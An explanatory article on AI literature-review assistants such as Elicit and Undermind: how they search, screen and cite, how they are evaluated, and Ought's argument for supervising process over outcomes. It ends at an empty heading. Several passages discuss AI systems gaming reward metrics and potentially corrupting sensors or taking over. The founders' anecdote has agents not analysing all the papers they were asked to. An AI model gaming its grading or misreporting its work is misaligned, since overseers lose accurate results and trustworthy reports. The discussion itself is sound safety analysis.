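# Elicit and AI literature-review assistants in AI safety research

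## How AI literature-review tools search, read and report

An AI literature-review assistant is software that searches for research papers, reads them and reports their findings with citations. These tools spread after large language models, programs that learn to predict text, proved able to summarise and classify documents. The best studied is Elicit, which began at Ought, a nonprofit that hoped to make AI reasoning safer by supervising its steps. Undermind, Perplexity and the "Deep Research" products of OpenAI and Google do related work in different ways. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, have the same reasons as other scientists to use these tools. They face an added difficulty because much of their literature is on forums and preprint servers instead of in journals.

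A literature review gathers existing findings on a question so that a researcher does not repeat settled work or build on a result that has since been overturned. The strictest form, the systematic review, follows a written protocol for searching, selecting and extracting, so that others can repeat it. The work is slow. Elicit's founders, Byun and Stuhlmüller, wrote in an essay for the OECD that a search depends on the right keywords, and that a researcher may spend hours or days finding the phrase another field uses for the same idea. Reviews also become outdated. In May 2026, Elicit cited a count of 8,477 systematic reviews published between 2003 and 2024, of which 64.3% had never been updated.

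Suppose a safety researcher wants to know whether training on graded outcomes makes models game the grading. Developers often train a system end to end on how good its final result looks, a method known as outcome supervision. The nonprofit Ought argued in *What Elicit looks like* (2022) that this gives more powerful systems an incentive to game their reward metrics. The researcher wants experimental evidence on whether they do.

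### From question to cited report

As phrased, the question is too broad for one search. "Graded" could refer to human ratings, automatic tests or a second model acting as judge, and results from game-playing programs may not apply to language models. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search*, advises Undermind's users to keep each query narrow enough that perhaps 10 to 50 papers are relevant. The researcher might therefore ask separately whether language models exploit flaws in automatic graders, whether this behaviour generalises to tasks outside training, and whether checking each reasoning step reduces it. If the software resolves the ambiguity without telling the researcher, it may give a good answer to a related question they didn't ask.

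A search can match words or meaning. A keyword search returns documents that contain chosen words, which users can combine with operators such as AND and OR. Elicit also lets users restrict a word to the title or look for two words within a set distance of each other. Anyone who repeats the query on the same index gets the same papers. But a search for "game the grading" would miss most of the relevant work, because researchers in the field use the terms "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "reward tampering".

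Semantic search gets around this by ranking documents by closeness of meaning to the question. A language model converts the question and each paper's text into vectors, long lists of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings lie near each other. The software then scores each paper, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the paper's. A score near 1 indicates that the texts are closely related, even if they share no keywords. Elicit acknowledges that semantic search is less transparent and less reproducible than keyword search. Its May 2026 version lets a reviewer run both types of search and merge the results.

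Software can also search by citation, starting from one good paper and going back through its references and forward to later papers that cite it. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) tested a pipeline that followed bibliographies and found that it retrieved far more of the target papers than plain database queries did.

When a search misses a known paper, Tay recommends in *Better AI Search Rubrics* looking it up directly in the underlying index, because the remedy depends on the cause. The index may not contain the paper, the query may not match it, or the ranking may have placed it too low. Gaps in the index are a serious problem for safety research. Elicit includes preprints from arXiv, where much machine-learning work first appears, but excludes books, dissertations and non-academic publications. Its paper search will therefore not find an experiment described only in a forum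 post, even if the researcher rewords the question.

Ranking determines which papers users see. A semantic search can score every paper in the index, so the software has to cut the list off, often after a slower model has reordered the top results. The ranking could go wrong for our example question. Education research also uses the words "training" and "grading", so papers about students who game exams may rank above papers about models that game rewards.

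The next step is screening, in which a person or a model decides which papers meet the review's criteria. Reviewers usually screen titles and abstracts first and full texts afterwards. The researcher might keep a paper if it trained a model to raise a score and checked whether the score rose without the intended behaviour, and reject it if it only argued that this could happen. Abstracts are a weak guide to such criteria. A paper on better coding agents may mention only in its fifth section that the agent learned to edit the tests, and screening by abstract alone will reject it. Elicit stores a reason and a supporting quotation with each decision because PRISMA 2020, the main reporting guideline for systematic reviews, calls for a record of exclusions.

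Data extraction collects predefined facts from each remaining paper in a table. Useful columns for our question would be the model, the grader, the method of detecting gaming and the share of attempts that involved gaming. A language model can copy the figure for the wrong model, mistake the baseline for the trained system or fill a cell with something the paper doesn't support. When Elicit can't access a full paper, it uses the title and abstract, so it can miss the share of gamed attempts if that appears only in a figure near the end.

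Finally, the software writes a synthesis. Most products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from passages in the retrieved papers and attaches citations. The summary may generalise a result about one model to all models. It may also count the same evidence more than once if three papers analyse one set of training runs. Elicit says its most thorough setting will catch a medical version of this problem, in which several publications report on the same participants. Such checks cannot recover a paper lost at the search step, and the finished report may not show that anything is missing.

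### Four ways of building the tool

Byun and Stuhlmüller described an early version of Elicit that split a review into small tasks. It was built partly on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and used separate models to search, summarise, classify and extract data, with ordinary software running the steps in a fixed order. The current Systematic Review product keeps that order. It draws on about 138 million papers compiled from the databases Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed. As of May 2026, a review could gather, screen and extract data from up to 40,000 papers and synthesise up to 200 of them in a report, according to Elicit. Each extracted value links to the quotation, table or figure behind it, so a reviewer can check it without searching the whole paper.

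In 2025 the company began to rebuild the product around an agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps and calls other software to carry them out. Byun said in *Radically Better Reasoning*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the work started in March or April. Stuhlmüller explained the design with an informal trial in which he asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he then asked how many they had analysed, models replied that they had not done all 100. This is an anecdote from a competitor, but it shows the failure that Elicit's engineers set out to prevent. Their agent writes a short program in a special-purpose language, for instance "screen all these papers, then extract data from all of them", and conventional software executes it, so paper 9,999 goes through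 the same process as paper 5. This ensures that each step runs, but a model still makes the judgement within the step and can get it wrong.

Elicit launched the agent in beta in December 2025 (Elicit, 2025). The version it announced in August 2026 searches patents, regulatory databases and the web as well as papers, and cites sources for each sentence. The choice of mode matters to safety researchers because Systematic Review searches only academic and clinical sources, while the agent can also find forum posts. Users may have to tell the agent to search the web, however. Tay asked it to find papers that a given article could have cited but did not. It usually succeeded when the prompt included "search the web", because Elicit's academic search could find the article but not its reference list. Tay calls this the "invisible menu" problem, meaning that a prompt box gives users little idea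 of what an agent can do or how it carried out a task.

Undermind, founded by two physicists from MIT, focuses more on the search. *Undermind.ai* (Tay, 2024) explains the original method, drawing on the company's white paper. The software ran a first search, and GPT-4 classified each result as "highly relevant", "closely related" or "not relevant". The software then used the relevant papers to adapt the next search, much as a person picks up new terms and follows references while reading. Early versions searched only arXiv, and later ones moved to Semantic Scholar.

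Undermind also estimates when to stop searching. As a search uses up the relevant papers in an index, new ones turn up less often, and Undermind fits an exponential curve to that decline. Suppose the first 50 papers yield 20 relevant ones and the next 50 yield 6. If each further batch yields 30% as many as the batch before, the total approaches 20 / (1 − 0.3), or about 29 papers, and the search has already found 26 of them, roughly 91%. The estimate only covers papers that the search could have found. If economists had studied the gaming of targets using terms that no round of the search covered, their papers would not affect the estimate.

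In *Undermind.ai*, a review in a library journal, Giustini (2025) reported a wait of 8 to 10 minutes for a ranked list with match scores, and considered the lack of a reproducible search strategy Undermind's main weakness. *Undermind.ai platform has been revamped with the Undermind projects feature* (Tay, 2026) reports that users can now collect the results of several searches in one library and have separate agents plan searches and write reports, while the older one-shot version remains available as "Classic". In autumn 2026, Undermind's home page advertised searches that review thousands of papers, including the full text of those that are open access or uploaded by the user.

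Perplexity is a general-purpose answer engine that says it draws its content from the web in real time and cites news organisations, academic publications and other sources. Its appeal is speed. A query could tell our researcher within moments that the usual name for the problem is reward hacking. The answer would rest on whatever pages the search returned, with no screening criteria and no table. Perplexity also has a slower mode, Deep Research, which searches and reads repeatedly for two to four minutes, according to a February 2025 company announcement reposted by the trade site Gilbane.

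That feature is a deep research agent, a language model that plans and runs many searches by itself and then writes a long report with citations. The United Nations University dates Google's product to 11 December 2024 and OpenAI's to 2 February 2025. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) define deep research by how much searching and reasoning it requires. In *Why I Think Academic Deep Research*, Tay divides the products into two layers, one that searches repeatedly and one that writes a report from the results. This division is useful to readers because a report can be well written even when the search behind it was limited.

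Given the question about grading, an agent of this kind might open a laboratory's blog post, follow a link to a preprint, find the term "specification gaming" there and search again. It can reach the forums where safety researchers publish, but it then has to weigh forum comments against controlled experiments, with no protocol unless the user supplies one. Some agents can also use private sources. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced Google agents that work across the web or a customer's own material.

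### Measuring what a tool finds and cites

Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of relevant papers that a search or screen finds. Precision is the share of the papers it returns or keeps that are relevant. Tay gives an example of each. If an expert knows of 20 relevant papers and 8 appear in the top 30 results, recall at 30 is 40%. If 7 of the top 10 results are relevant, precision at 10 is 70%. Specificity, which applies to screening, is the share of irrelevant papers that a screen rejects.

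The three can diverge widely. Suppose our researcher's search returns 1,000 papers, of which 40 are relevant, and the screen sorts them like this:

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Irrelevant | 28 | 932 | 960 |

Recall is 32/40, or 80%. Specificity is 932/960, or 97%, but precision is only 32/60, or 53%, so nearly half of the papers the researcher goes on to read are irrelevant. If the search had returned 10,000 papers with the same 40 relevant ones, a screen with the same recall and specificity would have kept about 290 irrelevant papers, and precision would have fallen to about 10%.

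Recall is the hardest of these to establish because it requires knowing the full set of relevant papers. Testers often use the reference list of a published review as that set. Tay warns that a tool may find the same review and take papers from its references, which inflates its recall score. The list may also be a poor standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* states in its full title that human citation lists "are not a ground truth".

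Citations need a separate check because a report can include the right papers and still misuse them. A fabricated citation is a reference or link to a source that does not exist. If the report on our question credited a result to "Halvorsen and Reyes (2023), *Grader Exploitation in Reward-Trained Agents*", a title invented for this example, a search would not find the paper. An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim. For example, a report might state that models gamed their graders in a third of training runs and cite Ought's 2022 passage on incentives. The link would work and the passage would be on topic, but it does not contain that measurement.

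Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, makes the same distinction between "ghost references" and failures of source faithfulness. A model that writes references from memory can invent a plausible title. A product that cites only records from its own database is unlikely to do this, but the database doesn't stop it from citing a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support. Often the paper supports part of the claim, as when it found gaming in one small model and the report cites it for language models in general. A reader can catch a fabricated citation by looking it up, but has to open the source and compare it with the report's sentence to catch an unsupported one.

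## Ought's case for automating reasoning, and the objections to it

Elicit splits a review into separate steps because of its founders' theory about how people should build AI. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun published the theory in April 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from Ought, the nonprofit that then ran Elicit. The essay places AI systems on a spectrum from outcome supervision, or training on final results, to process supervision, in which developers build a system from steps that people can understand, and supervise each step directly. The founders credited any new ideas in the essay mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

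### The argument

Ought's argument starts with tasks whose outcomes take a long time to observe. A developer can soon find out whether a video kept people watching, but may wait decades to learn whether an AI policy worked. Ought includes alignment research, policy and long-range forecasting among these tasks, for which collecting outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". It argues that if developers know only how to train on outcomes, AI will improve faster at persuading people than at helping them plan.

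Where outcomes are available, a capable system may learn to game them. Developers can't specify everything they want, so they train on a proxy such as human ratings, which doesn't fully separate good work from work that looks good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected AI systems to eventually corrupt sensors or institutions if that were the easier way to get a high score, which could end in an AI takeover. In a milder example, a model trained on readers' ratings of finished literature reviews could learn to cite many papers in a confident tone, whether or not it had read them.

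The founders proposed judging a system by how it works. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. An AI system built this way would need no outcome data, and its developers would not optimize its parts for an overall score.

The last premise is that developers may become locked in to outcome-based training. Once they can measure a system's overall performance, they can almost always improve it by training all the parts together. The parts then lose their separate meanings, which are hard to restore. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that process-based systems could resist this by rejecting changes that made any part's role less clear, but they admitted that developers would be more strongly drawn to outcome-based training. They concluded that developers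 should learn to build process-based systems before AI became powerful enough for the choice to be critical.

The first premise would justify a process-based research tool even if AI never became dangerous. The proposed solution is more doubtful, because the supervisor has to judge each step and can mistake a bad step for a good one.

### Splitting a question into parts

Ought's method for building such systems was factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small questions that people or models can answer and check separately. Its staff gave an example in August 2022: "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the researchers dealing with them know who is receiving the treatment. A model that answers from the whole paper at once may rely on a general impression. Ought's version worked down to the question "Does this paragraph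 state there was a placebo?" A full breakdown might look like this:

1. Did the study compare the treatment with a placebo? Ask of each paragraph whether it states that there was one.
2. Did the participants know what they were receiving? Ask of each paragraph whether it describes how the researchers concealed this.
3. Did the researchers who treated and assessed them know? Search the paragraphs again for an answer.
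4. Combine the answers, and report any that are missing.

At the lowest level, the model returns a confidence level and the relevant phrases, which a reviewer can check in seconds. The method can still fail if the evidence is spread over several paragraphs or if the paper uses the phrase "matching capsules" instead of "placebo". Errors also accumulate. Elicit's early review workflow combined about ten subtasks. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and no later step catches them, the chain is right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is 90%. Splitting a task therefore helps only if the steps are very reliable or someone checks them.

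Ought chose literature review as the first application because people have little reason to trust a review unless its process was sound. Stuhlmüller and Byun gave the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements, who would discard any study that covered a different population or had a high risk of bias, then broaden the question and search again if no studies remained. The person's health afterward would be a poor test of the review, since someone who takes iron and feels better may have recovered for another reason. Ought chose researchers as its first users because they care about good reasoning and because research is a bottleneck to progress elsewhere. About 1,500 people a month used Elicit at the time. Ought planned to expand from reviews to other research tasks and eventually to reasoning in general.

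### Whether AI can help with alignment research

People already disagreed about how much such a tool could contribute to AI safety. In spring 2022, Ought offered prizes of $200 to $2,000 for descriptions of alignment research tasks that AI might do, and quoted both sides when introducing the contest. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, favoured "automating alignment research using sufficiently aligned AI systems", which could then help find better solutions. Christiano thought getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly.

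Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, disagreed. He argued that this research requires so much power that any system able to do it would be dangerous, however its developers built it. He compared wanting a safely weak system that could do such work to "asking for nonwet water".

Ought suspected that the two sides might have different tasks in mind, so it asked entrants for a context, an input, an ideal output and 2 to 20 examples. Its own samples ranged from explaining a technical choice in a paper to proposing and criticising ways to make a model report what it knows about events its overseers can't see. One entrant suggested a tool to look for hidden errors in past alignment writing, and thought that finding one real error would justify having people read through thousands of false alarms.

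Everyone in the debate could agree that AI would help a little, Ought wrote, but if it could automate an easy 70% of the work and do nothing for a hard 30%, the hard part would remain a bottleneck. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how tight the limit is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of working time that the tool affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does 70% of the work instantly, the whole job goes at most 1 / 0.3, or 3.3 times faster. A literature-review assistant affects a smaller share. If reading takes 20% of a researcher's time and the tool halves it, research goes 1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 1.11 times faster. Even instant reading would make it only 1.25 times faster. If checking the tool's output takes another 5% of the original time, the speedup from halving the reading falls from 1.11 to 1.05.

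The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. In practice, researchers could avoid a wasted project by finding a paper that shows the idea has already failed, or waste one by missing a paper. The formula also doesn't address Yudkowsky's objection, which was about danger rather than hours of work.

### Whether the parts are safer than the whole

In August 2022, a questioner objected to Ought's staff that the small models inside a process-based system might themselves be misaligned, and asked why, if limits on their size and tasks could make them safe, similar measures wouldn't work for one large model. The staff replied that small models with narrow jobs are easier to verify, and that a model with little computation and memory has less room to hide knowledge from its overseers. They did not expect to eliminate end-to-end training, but thought that reducing it would help.

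Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023) examines a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who had cited Ought's essay. In Karnofsky's version, an AI system can think unobserved for hours inside a sealed environment before it proposes a step, such as sending an email. People audit a sample of the proposals and train the system on their judgements. They never train it on what happens after the step, so a system that manipulates a supplier isn't rewarded if the manipulation works. Byrnes later noted that the idea is also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

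Byrnes accepted that this solves one narrow problem, because training would no longer reinforce real-world power-seeking that pays off. It does not solve goal misgeneralisation, in which a system acquires a goal that fits its training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. Byrnes also expected the method to carry a very high "alignment tax", meaning a loss of capability in exchange for safety. For example, an AI system designing an aeroplane might propose asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. An auditor could not recognise this as the one useful question among thousands of similar ones without learning much of what the system knew about the project.

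Byrnes set Ought's version aside because it depends on limiting the hidden processing within each step. But one of Byrnes's doubts still applies to it. With steps that small, Byrnes would no longer worry about hidden plans, but would doubt that the system could do much useful work. Literature review is a favourable case, since an auditor can check a paragraph for a placebo without knowing the rest of the project. Original alignment research is probably closer to the question about the bolts.

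### The record of end-to-end training

Stuhlmüller and Byun raised another objection themselves. They described the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning." Researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems, which end-to-end training later replaced. One reader of Ought's essay predicted that anyone maintaining a process-based system would face strong pressure to switch to end-to-end training too. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to survive for economic reasons, as when many robots can share one vision network. Another reader doubted that complex modular systems were easier to make safe, and suggested using scarce human supervision to specify the outcome better.

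A year later, an experiment at OpenAI supported process supervision. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a fixed model write many solutions to each of several hard mathematics problems. A separate reward model scored the solutions, and the researchers counted how often the top-scoring one had the right answer. They trained one reward model only on whether final answers were correct, and another on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. The latter scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct.

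The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. On newer exam questions in science and mathematics, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on outcomes. The two large models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical sets, and supervising steps again gave better results. They cited Stuhlmüller and Byun on the safety advantages of supervising steps and called the result a "negative alignment tax" because the safer method also performed better.

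The result was narrower than that phrase suggests. Lightman and colleagues tested how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions. They did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they could not see whether that model would learn to game the step scores. They also left open whether the advantage extended beyond mathematics.

Later developers ran into the gaming problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model by rewarding correct final answers in a set format, without constraining the reasoning. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek had found both kinds of learned reward model open to gaming in large-scale training, so it did not use them for reasoning tasks. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it had also tried rewarding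 individual steps early on, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether one was correct.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows the same problem in a model trained to edit video. With a fixed reward for good steps, the process score kept rising while the outcome score fell, perhaps because the model spent its limited turns on inspection and reflection. When the researchers phased out the process reward partway through training, the model matched outcome-only training on three types of task (0.568 against 0.559) and improved more on a fourth. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), however, reports that models reach correct answers by invalid methods, and conjectures that rewarding only the answer encourages this.

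These experiments bear only indirectly on Ought's design, because they score the steps of a single model, whereas Ought wanted to train components separately. Still, any component trained on human approval could learn to produce work that merely looks right. *VeriGate* (2026) points to a condition that explains many of the results so far: outcome rewards are hard to game when a trustworthy checker exists. Mathematics and programming often have such a checker, but no program can certify that a literature review found every relevant paper. Ought's first premise therefore still holds for reviews, though Ought's claim that its design avoids gaming looks weaker.

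### Capabilities research and one-sided evidence

A good AI research assistant also helps people who are trying to make AI more powerful. Ought acknowledged this in 2022 but expected to reduce risk overall, by helping people think more and better about safety and by moving developers towards designs that are easier to align. It argued that if Elicit were useful enough to greatly speed up capabilities work, it would be just as useful for safety work.

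A tool that helps machine learning researchers may not help alignment researchers if the two groups read different literature. One early user found Elicit far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment, because it did not cover the alignment forums. Ought said it planned to focus on safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, but admitted it was "not doing this very well today". It also promised to change its plans if the downsides turned out to outweigh the benefits.

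Easier search may also help people find support for what they already believe. Ought's staff distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident from those who want it. They aimed to make good reasoning at least as easy for the first group as finding one-sided evidence. They thought the second group would eventually gain no more from Elicit than from other AI search tools, and that better tools would make misleading arguments easier to expose. But someone still has to check those arguments, so this offers little protection to a researcher who asks only for evidence that a favoured method works.

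### From nonprofit to company

In September 2023, Ought spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought's independent board, made up of Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, approved the sale of the nonprofit's intellectual property with help from lawyers and an outside valuation. Ought kept a stake in the company and transferred most of its staff there. It expected to do very little for the next few years, but might resume work if Elicit returned profits.

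The new company raised $9 million in seed funding and reported more than 200,000 users a month, including researchers at OpenAI and the drug company Novartis. In a statement on AI safety that October, Elicit said it would show users, companies and AI laboratories how process-based systems could work in practice. In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, it published an essay arguing that reinforcement learning could not deliver safe, long-term intelligence. The next month Elicit announced another $22 million to expand beyond academia.

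By June 2026, when the founders spoke to The Cognitive Revolution, Elicit worked with seven of the 20 largest life-science companies. Academics and other individuals were still the largest group of users, but Byun described a growing business helping drug companies rank possible drug targets and justify their products to regulators and insurers. Elicit's design suits these customers, who need evidence they can trace. But they also give the company less reason to concentrate on conceptual safety research, which Ought had planned to do.

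The founders had become less certain about the original theory. Stuhlmüller joked that they had been "young and naive" to put so much weight on process, and said that whether to check process or outcomes was still an open question. But he thought the basic problem remained. When agents in his informal trial did not analyse all 100 papers, he blamed training on outcomes, since a reader who saw only the finished analysis would not have noticed the omission. The trial doesn't establish that cause, because limits on time or cost could also make an agent stop early.

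Elicit's answer is to have a model write workflows that ordinary software then runs. This is a more modest form of process supervision than the one Ought proposed in 2022, because the models are still trained on outcomes. It makes the most difference for questions whose answers can't be checked by looking at them. Stuhlmüller noted that if a tool reports that no paper contradicts a finding, the only proof is a search that would have found such a paper if one existed. Even a complete record of the steps has limits. Around 2021, Ought built software for viewing long chains of model calls, and Byun said they learned from it that reading every step in order is an inefficient way to find errors. She favours separate tests, such as changing an input to see whether the conclusion changes.

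General agents may well make this kind of product unnecessary. Their developers have far more money and computing power, and new models have tended to need less structure than earlier ones. The developers can also add structure themselves, and Stuhlmüller believed that Anthropic had recently launched a workflow feature with similar properties. He also used his own company's agent to redo the experiments from one of his old papers, which took about ten minutes and called for flexibility more than a fixed procedure. He expects questions that require proof of a thorough search to remain harder for general models "for a while", but did not say how long.

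## Whether the tools find and extract the right evidence

In May 2026, Elicit announced that its screening software alone "approaches the accuracy of two human reviewers". Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, judged an earlier version a "useful adjunct" to conventional searching but not a replacement for it. The two verdicts partly concern different steps. Elicit was describing how well its models sort papers already gathered, while Lau and Golder also counted the papers that its search did not return.

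### Search

Lau and Golder took four recent health reviews and put each one's question to Elicit's paid Review mode in February and March 2025. The software listed the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant, then screened them against criteria that the researchers had adjusted to match the original review. A study counted as found only if it survived both steps. By that measure, Elicit's recall averaged 39.5%, against 94.5% for the original searches. Their published counts also show where the losses occurred:

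| Review | Studies in the original | Elicit's search found | Elicit's screen kept | Extra eligible studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| Physical activity | 50 | 23 | 12 | 1 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 195 | 104 | 70 | 11 |

The search alone found 104 of the 195 studies, or 53%. Of the 91 it missed, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit drew on, so gaps in the index explain at most 15 of the misses.

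The 94.5% figure excludes studies that both Elicit and the original reviewers missed, because the total for each review includes only studies that one or the other found. Average precision was 41.8% for Elicit and 7.55% for the original reviews, but these figures are not directly comparable because Elicit's was measured after screening and the other was measured on raw search results. Before screening, only 115 of Elicit's 2,000 results, or about 6%, were known to be eligible. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed, which is a better argument for using it as a supplement. Four were fertility trials absent from both MEDLINE and Embase, the main medical databases.

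Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, four of them Pfizer employees and four Elicit employees, report a much higher figure in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract. They used the titles of 888 reviews from Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of health care, as semantic search queries. The searches retrieved an average of 95.0% of the studies each review had included, counting only the 7,532 studies with a working DOI, a permanent identifier for papers.

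This test measured search alone, so its result should be compared with 53%, not 39.5%. The wording of the queries probably explains little of the remaining gap. Lau and Golder's question about breast reconstruction nearly repeated the title of the Cochrane review, yet the search found fewer than half of the review's studies. The DOI rule removes obscure studies that an index is likely to lack, but leaving out the 15 missed studies that were not in Semantic Scholar would raise the 2025 figure only to 58%.

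The size of the reviews may matter more. The 888 reviews averaged 8.5 countable studies, while the four in the 2025 test had between 41 and 56. It is easier to find all eight trials of one drug than 50 economic studies of ways to get people to exercise.

Recall also depends strongly on the length of the result list. Elicit's limit was 500 papers in early 2025. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a review that used Elicit, records lists of up to 1,000 papers in February 2026 and one of 5,000 that July. Tang and colleagues' abstract gives no cut-off. In July 2026, Elicit published a test of recall at different cut-offs, using 5,486 questions from BioASQ, a benchmark in which biomedical experts select papers sufficient to answer each question. Elicit found 39.0% of those papers in its first 10 results, 60.3% in its first 50 and 70.8% in its first 200.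 The best competitor at 200 results, a keyword search of the OpenAlex database, found 63.0%.

Elicit also changed between the two Cochrane comparisons. Its corpus grew from 126 million to 138 million papers, and it added keyword search in October 2025, although Tang and colleagues tested only semantic search. The index may have included the published Cochrane reviews, but a single semantic search does not follow references, so it is unlikely to have taken the answers from their reference lists. It would be a subtler problem if Elicit had tuned its ranking model on Cochrane reviews, which the abstract does not address.

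Longer lists, smaller reviews and a better product therefore all seem likely to have contributed, though how much each did is unknown. Rerunning the four 2025 reviews on the current version, with the list again limited to 500, would show how much the search itself has improved.

Most of the figures for Undermind come from its makers. They have described it as potentially 10 to 50 times better than Google Scholar, according to *Undermind.ai*, a librarian's page on the University of British Columbia's wiki. In late 2026, Undermind's *AI built for scientific literature* reported a test on 23 research goals, in which its deep search found 73% of the relevant papers within ten minutes. Four set-ups of OpenAI and Anthropic models with ordinary web search found 29% to 39%. In August 2026, Elicit reported finding 60.3% of the relevant papers in 50 results on the BioASQ benchmark, compared with 40.3%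 for the best general web search.

Each company chose the test on which it won, so the size of these leads is uncertain. The leads themselves are plausible, since Tay also finds that searching repeatedly, with a model judging relevance, beats a single semantic search. Librarians have spoken favourably of Undermind but have not measured its recall. The wiki page quotes a 2025 case study by Hunter, Booth and colleagues, who used Undermind for "targeted, conceptually driven searches" and concluded that such tools should complement a researcher's judgement.

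### Screening

Tang and colleagues tested abstract screening on 931 relevant and 5,162 irrelevant papers, which they gathered by reconstructing the MEDLINE searches of 108 Cochrane reviews. Elicit kept 96.9% of the relevant papers (its sensitivity) and rejected 92.5% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity). Of the papers it kept, 70.1% were relevant. On full texts, sensitivity was 99.5% and specificity 70.1%. If errors in search, abstract screening and full-text screening were independent, the three steps together would retain about 92% of the relevant studies (0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995), slightly above the 90% that Lau and Golder give as the minimum for a systematic review's search.

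The 70.1% precision will not carry over to most real searches, because it depends on the share of candidates that are relevant:

precision = (r × sensitivity) / (r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity))

Here r is the relevant share. It was 15% in the test pool, but a broad keyword search may return 1% or less. Suppose a search returns 5,000 papers, 50 of them relevant, and the screen performs exactly as it did in the test:

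| Pool | Relevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pool: 931 relevant of 6,093 | 902 | 387 | 70% |
| Broad search: 50 relevant of 5,000 | 48 | 371 | 12% |

The second row is realistic, since the original search for the physical activity review returned 4,868 records for 50 included studies. The screen would still reduce the reading from about 5,000 abstracts to about 420, but seven in eight of those 420 would be irrelevant. If nobody read them and the software summarised everything it had kept, the report would draw mostly on irrelevant papers.

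Specificity also depends on the pool, because some irrelevant papers are much easier to reject than others. In March 2025, Elicit reported 93.6% sensitivity but only 62.8% specificity, using 58 published reviews. Its irrelevant papers came from a rival semantic search engine, so most were probably close to the topic. A keyword search of MEDLINE also brings in papers that only share a term with the question. Some of the rise in specificity from 63% to 93% may therefore reflect easier papers, though Elicit had also released new screening models.

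Elicit put the performance of two human reviewers at 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity when screening abstracts, which would make its software slightly worse than people at keeping relevant papers and much better at rejecting irrelevant ones. Its announcement gives no source for the human figures. Unless the reviewers screened the same papers as the software, the comparison is weak evidence.

An outside test from the same months as Elicit's 2025 evaluation had worse results. In Lau and Golder's four reviews, the screen kept only 70 of the 104 relevant studies that the search had found, a sensitivity of 67%. Many of the rejections depended on details that an abstract may leave out, such as whether a study took place in the UK or how old its participants were. The software was also inconsistent. It kept nine studies published before 2015 although the criteria excluded them, and it scored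 two copies of one paper differently, accepting one and rejecting the other. Elicit had traced half of its wrongful rejections to badly generated criteria, which a reviewer can correct before screening, but Lau and Golder adjusted the criteria and still lost a third of the relevant studies.

Results for other products vary even more. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines* (Pandey, Sood and colleagues) compared ten commercial platforms with three human-led reviews. The study came from AstraZeneca, a potential customer for such products, and its November 2026 abstract does not name the platforms. Sensitivity on titles and abstracts ranged from 46% to 100%. The platforms saved 33% to 47% of the time, but their low specificity meant people had to check what the platforms kept. A good result for Elicit or any other single product is therefore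 weak evidence about the rest.

*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI screening of abstracts. A team from the drug company Astellas and a research contractor used a platform called Nested Knowledge to repeat a review of the costs of pancreatic cancer. The platform's screening model learned from human decisions during the review. Its recall stayed between 82% and 87%, and its precision was 40% at an early check. The model kept 251 abstracts, compared with 89 in the conventional review, but missed four eligible ones.

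These studies used different reviews, which makes it hard to rank the products. A study plan on the National Academies website describes a fairer comparison. The study would randomly assign AI tools to updates of 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews, and run the fully automated tasks ten times within a day to see whether the results change.

### Data extraction

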